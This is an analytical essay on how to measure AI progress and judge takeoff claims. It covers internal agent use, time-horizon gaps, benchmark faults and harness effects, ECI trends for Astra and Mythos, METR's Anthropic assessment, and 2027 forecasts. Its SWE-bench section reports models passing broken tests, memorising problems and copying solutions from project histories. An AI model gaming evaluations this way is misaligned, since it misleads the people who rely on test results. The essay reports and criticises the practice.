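The headcount question also resembles the test for an Automated Coder, where the answer would have to be all of a company's software engineers. The median answer of 40% is well short of that. The match isn't exact, because some people on a research team do more than write code, but repeating the question every few months would still track progress towards that milestone better than most benchmarks. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model.

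Researchers still credited people with most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining staff attributed every core idea they named to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff working on later training stages and safety monitoring attributed all the ideas to people.

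The agents' working time grew far more than the pace of progress did. Between May and October, it rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the industry since late 2024. Much of OpenAI's measurement period came before the surge in agent use, and better research methods take months to reach a finished model, so the effect of the surge may not have appeared yet.

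### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In September, Naam (2026) questioned in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* whether recursive self-improvement would lead to a sudden takeoff. With the November data, he had a more specific argument.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates that agents inside OpenAI succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. The figure for Google, which had published a similar chart when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, is about nine minutes. He compares these with the 80% time horizons that the companies' models should have on METR's tasks, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. Those benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times his figures for work inside the companies. He adds that the *AI 2027* scenario is too high by a factor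 of more than 100.

Part of the gap comes from whose time each measure uses. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes OpenAI's own engineer 16 minutes might take METR's testers more than two hours. Correcting for the full factor of ten leaves gaps of 3.3 and 4.1, or six to seven months of progress at METR's recent pace. But OpenAI describes task length only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimated the time for a capable outsider, most of that correction is unjustified and most of Naam's gap remains.

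Another part comes from requests that no one could have completed. METR checks its tasks and removes broken ones, whereas a researcher may give an agent an impossible job or forget to mention something essential. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions.

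Adjusting for ambiguity may not be justified at all. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is any good. Good employees cope with this, so an agent that needs perfect instructions is less useful than you would expect from its benchmark scores. Removing impossible requests makes the comparison fairer, but without the vague ones the test is easier than the real job.

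Even after generous corrections, Naam is probably right that the benchmarks overstate what agents can do alone in a real laboratory. Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion about internal tasks, based on a smaller gap of two- to threefold. The disagreement over takeoff depends more on whether the gap is growing, as Naam also claims.

### The level and the growth rate

A constant 33-fold gap between horizons on the benchmark and on real work is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as on METR's new suite, they would reach any given level about 18 months after the benchmark horizons did. That would move a forecast from 2027 to 2028 or 2029 without weakening the argument for a takeoff. Naam makes the same point, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings.

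He argues that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than that. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizon of OpenAI's models grew much less between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Google published data for only one period, so his claim about growth depends on OpenAI's data alone.

A rough check is possible with OpenAI's headline figures. METR's success curve has only two unknowns, so two success rates are enough to fit it. Placing the two ranges of task length at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

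| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure of 16 minutes agrees with Naam's, though partly by luck, because his includes adjustments and this one doesn't. The table supports him at 80% success but much less at 50%. Agents became far better at tasks they used to fail, but the length of task they could do reliably hardly changed. At 50%, the doubling time of five months is longer than METR's 3.6 months but shorter than the seven months METR measured for 2019 to 2025.

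The 80% figure in this check is unreliable because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had succeeded on 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the fitted curve would be steeper and its 80% horizon would be 36 minutes. Naam also had success rates for shorter tasks, so his estimate should be more reliable, but four months is a short time to establish a growth rate.

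The 80% horizon, 16 minutes in October 2026, would have to double 9.3 times to reach one working month. Agents would get there in July 2029 if it doubled every 3.6 months, in August 2030 if it doubled every five months, and in 2041 if it doubled every 19 months. The date therefore varies by more than a decade depending on the growth rate, whereas removing Naam's whole 33-fold gap would change it by only a year and a half at the fastest rate.

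Researchers can also benefit from agents well before they reach 80% reliability. For a three-hour task that needs half an hour of instructing and checking, the formula above implies that an agent saves time once it succeeds more than 17% of the time. At March's success rate of 23%, it saves 11 minutes on average. At October's 46%, it saves 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate therefore increased the time saved nearly fivefold, with reliability still under 50%. This suggests that the 50% horizon is the better guide to uplift in the near term, while the 80% horizon matters more for research that runs without human supervision. The calculation assumes that a person can recognise a failure within that half hour. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, which would reduce the saving.

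### From more code to more product

An agent that completes more tasks doesn't necessarily help a team finish more products. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as before, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic checks rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both stayed high. The paper concludes that the accumulated complexity later slowed the projects down.

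Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Kwa's formula sets output equal to code volume raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, the exponent is about 0.25, which would make writing code a quarter of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing changes and dealing with users. Kwa had assumed 0.5 for AI research. With 0.25, Anthropic's eightfold increase in code would imply an uplift of 1.7x instead of 2.8x. The 0.25 estimate is rough because the 180% increase in coding is the top of a range and publishing software is a different job from training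 models.

Downloads are a weaker test than releases. People have limited time for new software, so good new programs may mostly take users from existing ones. A programmer can also use AI to write a small personal tool that nobody else downloads. Still, if AI were already making software much more useful to the public, a rise in releases with no matching rise in downloads would be surprising.

### Adoption, revenue and profit

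AI sales have grown much faster than AI's measured effects on the firms that buy it. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed \$20 billion in 2025 and approached \$70 billion in September 2026, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears \$70B*. OpenAI counts more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses, the Tribune reports.

Surveys of firms show slower change. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question both times. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with revenue above \$1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

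Revenue can more than triple while adoption rises by only a fifth if existing customers use AI much more heavily. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use rose from just over \$600 a day in mid-August to \$2,400 a day in October. OpenAI also reports that users send about 50% more messages a day six months after joining than in their first month. That is decent evidence that people find the product useful, unless the figure leaves out those who stopped using it.

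A flat profit figure is also a poor measure of usefulness. Competing firms that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers. Others may spend as much on AI as they save, or need a year to reorganise before they save anything. McKinsey's question doesn't measure the size of the gain, so profits could have grown at the 37% of firms that already reported an effect.

Revenue shows that buyers expect a benefit worth the price, and renewals are better evidence than first purchases because the buyers have tried the product. But some customers are start-ups spending investors' money, and some large firms are experimenting because their competitors are. Usage-based revenue also rises when an agent fails, since a failed attempt costs the customer about as much as a successful one. Revenue is useful as an indicator of takeoff mainly because it pays for chips.

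AI revenues are also still small next to the world economy. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning roughly \$135 billion a year by the autumn of 2026, a little over 0.1% of world output. If their customers gained three times what they paid, the total benefit would be about 0.3% of world output, far less than a new industrial revolution would bring.

### Slow diffusion and the laboratory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this delay is typical. They distinguish between new AI methods, the products built on them, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use those products well. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

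"AI as Normal Technology" also argues against treating the number of users as a measure of change. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The paper predicts even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because institutions need evidence that a system is safe. On this view, even a very capable model would take decades to transform the economy.

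A takeoff that starts inside an AI company could avoid most of these delays. The company already has the computing infrastructure, its staff are experts in the technology, and it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a regulator before using an agent to debug its training code. In five months, OpenAI went from half a day of agent work per researcher to almost six days, while factory owners took decades to adopt electric motors on a comparable scale.

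Adoption inside OpenAI is still uneven, however. Researchers at the 90th percentile used about \$23,000 worth of agents a day in October, almost ten times the median. Either agents suit some jobs much better than others, or most researchers haven't yet learned to use them as intensively. OpenAI's training work was also disrupted after the July attack on Hugging Face, when the company temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and brought it back with heavy restrictions. Its use of computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

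Fast adoption in the laboratory doesn't guarantee fast progress either, because the remaining work may be what agents do worst. OpenAI says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote in August. If agents learn to plan well, a Superhuman AI Researcher could appear within a few years without contradicting Narayanan and Kapoor's account of factories and hospitals. Their argument would then apply to later progress, because such a system would still lack experience of many other jobs, and the organisations that could provide that experience change slowly.

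## How to tell a sustained gain from a launch effect

A launch effect is a rise in expectations at a model's release that later like-for-like measurements don't support. Nobody can be sure on launch day whether a new model has caused one, because those measurements don't exist yet. But six checks catch most errors. The early checks take a few minutes, while the later ones need months of data.

### Compare scores from the same harness

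ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the goal and the rules. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra headline scores of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, both dated 3 September 2026.

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. These are some of the results, with costs rounded to the nearest \$100:

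| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for \$26,100 | 98.6% for \$17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for \$40,700 | 99.9% for \$18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% for \$48,100 | 98.4% for \$19,300 |

The headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. Changing the harness adds 36 points when both runs use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at a reasoning effort of "none" (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

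Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that ARC Prize had measured for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a gain of 92 points, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points. OpenAI also tested Sol with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations and reported 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. If those settings match the Provider Adapter's, the gain with that harness was about 62 points. The popular comparison therefore exaggerated the gain, though it was very large by either fair method.

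Astra's two scores suit different purposes. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if the tester reports them and the cost. A customer deciding what to build with Astra can reasonably use the higher score, but anyone measuring progress between two models needs to use the same harness for both.

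### Look for faults in the test

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a slowdown.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Another problem's tests covered three bugs, although its description covered only one.

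In total, 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84%. The record was already 81%, which left little room for scores to reflect further progress, so the apparent slowdown was poor evidence that the models themselves were improving more slowly.

Contamination had the opposite effect, raising scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record score rose in six months.

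OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken, because an automated review found 200 broken problems and human engineers found 249.

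A model that solved only the sound problems would score at most 70%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete solution would pass. On others, a model might have guessed a hidden requirement or looked it up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

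Even so, the broken problems can't account for the whole improvement. Going from failing all of them to passing all of them would add 30 points, and the score rose by 57. At least 27 points came from sound problems, though copying or memorisation may have inflated those too. OpenAI found less memorisation than on the older test, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Models probably got much better at this kind of programming, but the size of the gain is unknown.

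In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50, so a chart that joins scores from before and after June mixes results from two different tests. Astra scored 97.6% on that tier, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Even a much better model could gain only another 2.4 points, which readers could mistake for the end of progress in mathematics.

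### Find out who measured it and whether anyone can repeat it

The first numbers at a launch usually come from the company selling the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's published metrics after the launch. Such corrections are a good reason to wait a few days before comparing models, since the original numbers keep circulating.

Who gets early access can also skew the first reviews. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that enthusiasts had received early access and sceptics had not. He still thought the model looked impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic descriptions of the ARC-AGI-3 games, an approach he had long advocated. He mainly asked how robust this ability would be outside the test, a question that early enthusiasts had little reason to investigate.

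ARC Prize's scores are better evidence because ARC Prize didn't make the model and tested it on games that it calls semi-private. Publishing all of a test's problems lets outsiders look for faults, but makes the answers more likely to end up in training data. OpenAI suggests having experts write new problems in private and paying trained reviewers to grade the answers, which is expensive. A cheaper compromise is for an independent group to keep most problems secret and publish enough examples for others to judge their quality.

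The public cannot check some claims. Anthropic interviewed its researchers about Claude Mythos Preview and concluded that the advances it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about that model's scores, quotes Anthropic as calling this finding its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was least able to substantiate publicly. The company gave outside reviewers more details, but everyone else has to decide how much to trust Anthropic and those reviewers.

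### Ask how reliably it works and what it costs

The Decoder noted that Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% time horizon in 2025, but that its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. Whether that was a large gain for a customer depends on how serious a failure would be for them.

Suppose each attempt costs $c$ to run and $v$ to check, and succeeds with probability $p$. If failures are independent and the user keeps trying, the average cost of a usable result is

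$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

For example, an attempt might cost \$10 to run and \$40 of an employee's time to check. At 50% success, each usable result costs \$100. Making the model free would reduce this to \$80, but raising its success rate to 80% at the original price would reduce it to \$62.50.

Costs also help distinguish a better model from a more expensive way of using the old one. Developers can often raise a score by spending more to let a model reason for longer. But with the Standard harness, Astra cost 46% less at maximum effort than at medium effort and scored 24 points higher, because it finished the games in fewer moves. It is therefore hard to attribute the higher score simply to OpenAI spending more on computation.

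A small gain announced at launch may be due to chance, so confirming it takes repeated measurements. When METR tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed at first to make progress. The Decoder reports that careful verification showed these gains were random noise.

### Look for the gain in other tests, companies and months

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes software development tasks, Astra scored 57.9%. ASCII.jp reports 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 55.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra is therefore a gain of about 21 points for an existing OpenAI customer, but its lead is only about two points for someone choosing between the companies.

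The narrow lead is evidence that the progress was real, because two companies are unlikely to reach the same level by accident. But both could have trained for the same kinds of tasks, so it matters that progress did not speed up on WeirdML's unusual problems, even though it did on other measures.

It takes time to tell a one-time jump from faster progress, because the two can look alike at first. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a sudden improvement and, afterward, a trend roughly two to three times as steep as that of other models. If one company jumps 4 points and then improves by 6 points a year, while another makes no jump but improves by 14 points a year, both will have gained 7 points after six months. After 18 months, the first will have gained 13 points and the second 21.

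Measures other than tests can also help. In spring 2026, Todd pointed out that the price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling about 30% annually. Developers can't train a model to do well on that measure. However, the price could rise because more people are using coding agents, even if model development isn't speeding up.

### Compare the release with the trend

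OpenAI presented Astra as the start of the AGI era. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the record had stood at 162 on 23 April 2026. Astra scored 167 on 3 September, a gain of 5 points in 133 days. At the existing pace of 14 to 15 points a year, the expected gain was

$$\frac{133}{365}\times 14 \approx 5.1 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{133}{365}\times 15 \approx 5.5.$$

Astra was therefore in line with the trend. If the pace had doubled, the gain would have been more than 10 points. Another edition of Epoch AI's data puts Astra at 166, which doesn't change the conclusion.

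Comparing two models gives a fairly rough estimate of the gain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, the record holder in April, extended about 3 points either way. If Astra's score is equally uncertain and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 9 points. That range makes a doubling of the earlier pace unlikely but is consistent with a 50% increase.

The apparent rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June, and measuring from there gives a gain of 4.5 points in about three months, or roughly 18 points a year, which might look like an acceleration. A line through many models is less likely to mislead. Astra was only a point or two above the prediction from Epoch AI's line, and well inside its interval.

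The trend was so steep that staying on it was hardly a disappointment. By the rule of thumb Naam uses, Astra's five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon in a little over four months. OpenAI's talk of a new era described the pace poorly, but a sceptic who took "on trend" to mean that AI had stalled would have been further from the truth.

### Why Claude Mythos Preview looked above trend

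Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 61 days after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score on AECI, the company's own version of the index, rose from about 153 to 161. The earlier trend would have added 2.6 points in that time.

The size of the speed-up depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated 1.86x if it began with Opus 4.5 and 4.28x if it began with Opus 4.6, but the higher figure depends almost entirely on one model. The essay calculated that if the jump marked a new pace, with time horizons doubling every month, they would exceed 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. However, it concluded that Mythos was probably an outlier. In November, METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the monthly doublings didn't happen.

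Chance became a more plausible explanation for the Mythos result nine days after the announcement, when Claude Opus 4.7 was back on the old trend. It became less plausible later in the year, when adding newer internal models raised the estimate of the company's speed-up from 1.7x to 1.9x. If Mythos had been a fluke, adding those models should have lowered the estimate.

**Catch-up** could still explain Anthropic's acceleration, since outside estimates put Mythos on the industry's trend. Naam thinks much of it came from closing the gap with competitors. Anthropic set the record among public models in June, but it hasn't released its newest models, so nobody can use Epoch AI's index to test whether its progress slowed after it caught up.

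A larger training run fits the high price of Mythos and leaked information about a new tier of models larger than Opus. It would also explain why Opus 4.7, a model from the smaller tier, was back on trend. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic had used about $10^{27}$ FLOP. According to the essay, the industry's long-run trend would predict roughly that amount, so the run may have been unusually large for Anthropic but not for the industry.

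METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration over the following months. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be right, since a company can also spend on staff, data and experiments.

The hypothesis that the acceleration was real did poorly on its first public tests. Todd had estimated that Mythos should have an 80% time horizon of around six hours if Anthropic's index was a good guide, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes, about half that. Todd also suggested checking whether the next one or two major releases were above the trend on the ECI, and Astra was not clearly above it.

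In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with Anthropic otherwise keeping its old pace. The evidence for real acceleration came from newer internal models, which the public couldn't use and which don't fit that explanation.

A larger training run and some catching up best explain the Mythos jump. But Anthropic's faster pace seems to have continued after it, which neither a fluke nor a single large training run would explain. Anthropic said that people were responsible for the advances behind Mythos, so the model is weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development by then, even if it did so a few months later.

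### Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

METR's November assessment was much more thorough than a launch announcement, but the same checks apply. The claim is that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and that AI is responsible. The table covers only the first part.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable scores | Passes within Anthropic | METR used AECI for both periods, but the scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's index |
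| Sound test | Undecided | Private problems are harder to memorise, but outsiders can't look for faults, and many are close to saturation |
| Independent and repeatable | Partly passes | METR is independent, but outsiders can't repeat its work |
| Reliability and cost | Undecided | A rise in AECI doesn't show how dependable the models are or what their results cost |
| Other tests, companies and months | Mixed | The faster pace lasted about a year across many tests, but including all developers reduces it to 1.4x |
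| Above the old trend | Passes for some acceleration, undecided for a doubling | The interval is 1.5x to 2.8x, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow |

METR showed its independence in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's earlier risk report did not adequately support the report's own conclusion. Its researchers also hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi. That makes their finding less likely to be the result of wishful thinking. Greenblatt, who didn't work on the assessment, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

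The failure to repeat the result is more serious because it is unlikely to be resolved soon. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic argued, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, that the redacted details could help others to go faster. If he is right, the information that would best support METR's conclusion is also what Anthropic has the strongest reason to hide. Naam considers this irresponsible and wants AI companies to compete on openness, following OpenAI's publication of its internal task results.

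The second part of the claim, that AI caused the doubling, needs different evidence. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's 80% estimate. The uplift that Kwa inferred from code volume implies an overall speed-up well below 2x, and Imas and Garicano's work suggests a larger role for spending. People without access to Anthropic's data therefore can't tell whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

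Anthropic could settle part of this question without revealing how it trains models. If it released the models it finished between July and October, Epoch AI could score them alongside other developers' models. Anthropic could also publish yearly growth rates for its research staff and experiment compute, without the totals, so that economists could estimate how much acceleration those inputs explain.

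### What to watch in 2027

People who expect a rapid takeoff and people who expect gradual progress have both published forecasts that can be checked against results in 2027. Some of these forecasts are so far apart that the result could fall between them. The *AI 2027* scenario implied that by the end of 2027 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take people more than a year, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks.

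A doubling time of seven months would take Mythos's 3 hours 6 minutes in March 2026 to about 25 hours by the end of 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months would take it to about 177 hours, slightly more than a working month. Either result would show that the experts' forecasts were too slow and those in *AI 2027* too fast, so an error by one side wouldn't prove the other right.

The dividing line for the ECI is 184 at the end of 2027, 14 points above the 170 that Epoch AI's trend reaches at the start of that year. METR sees a significant risk that further progress will make the acceleration even faster, while Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow from about 2027. Neither has published an ECI forecast, so 184 only marks the point between faster and slower progress.

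The most useful early check on work inside companies comes in the middle of the year, by which time Todd extrapolates that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research. If Anthropic keeps publishing its ratings, outsiders will be able to see whether Claude's share of the work has passed half, although ratings made by Anthropic's own models also need outside checking.

The forecasts below date from different times, and some conflict more directly than others. For example, Redwood Research's estimate predates METR's assessment, and Marcus was forecasting AGI in general. Several of the rapid forecasts also assume no deliberate slowdown.

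| Date | Observation | Rapid view | Gradual view |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2027 | Doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon | Keeps getting shorter (*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*) | Returns to about seven months in 2026 or 2027 (*METR Time Horizons*) |
| Mid-2027 and end of 2027 | AI's share of research at Anthropic | Claude leads by mid-year and plausibly does nearly everything by December (Todd, quoted by Zvi) | Chance of fully automated AI research just under 30% even by the end of 2028 (Redwood Research) |
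| End of 2027 | METR's 80% time horizon | More than a year (*AI 2027*) | Probably under eight hours (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| End of 2027 | Best score on the ECI | Above 184 if progress accelerates further, a risk METR considers significant | Below 184 if progress slows as Ord expects |
| End of 2027 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% chance that it has arrived (Lifland and colleagues) | No AGI before January 2029 (Marcus) |
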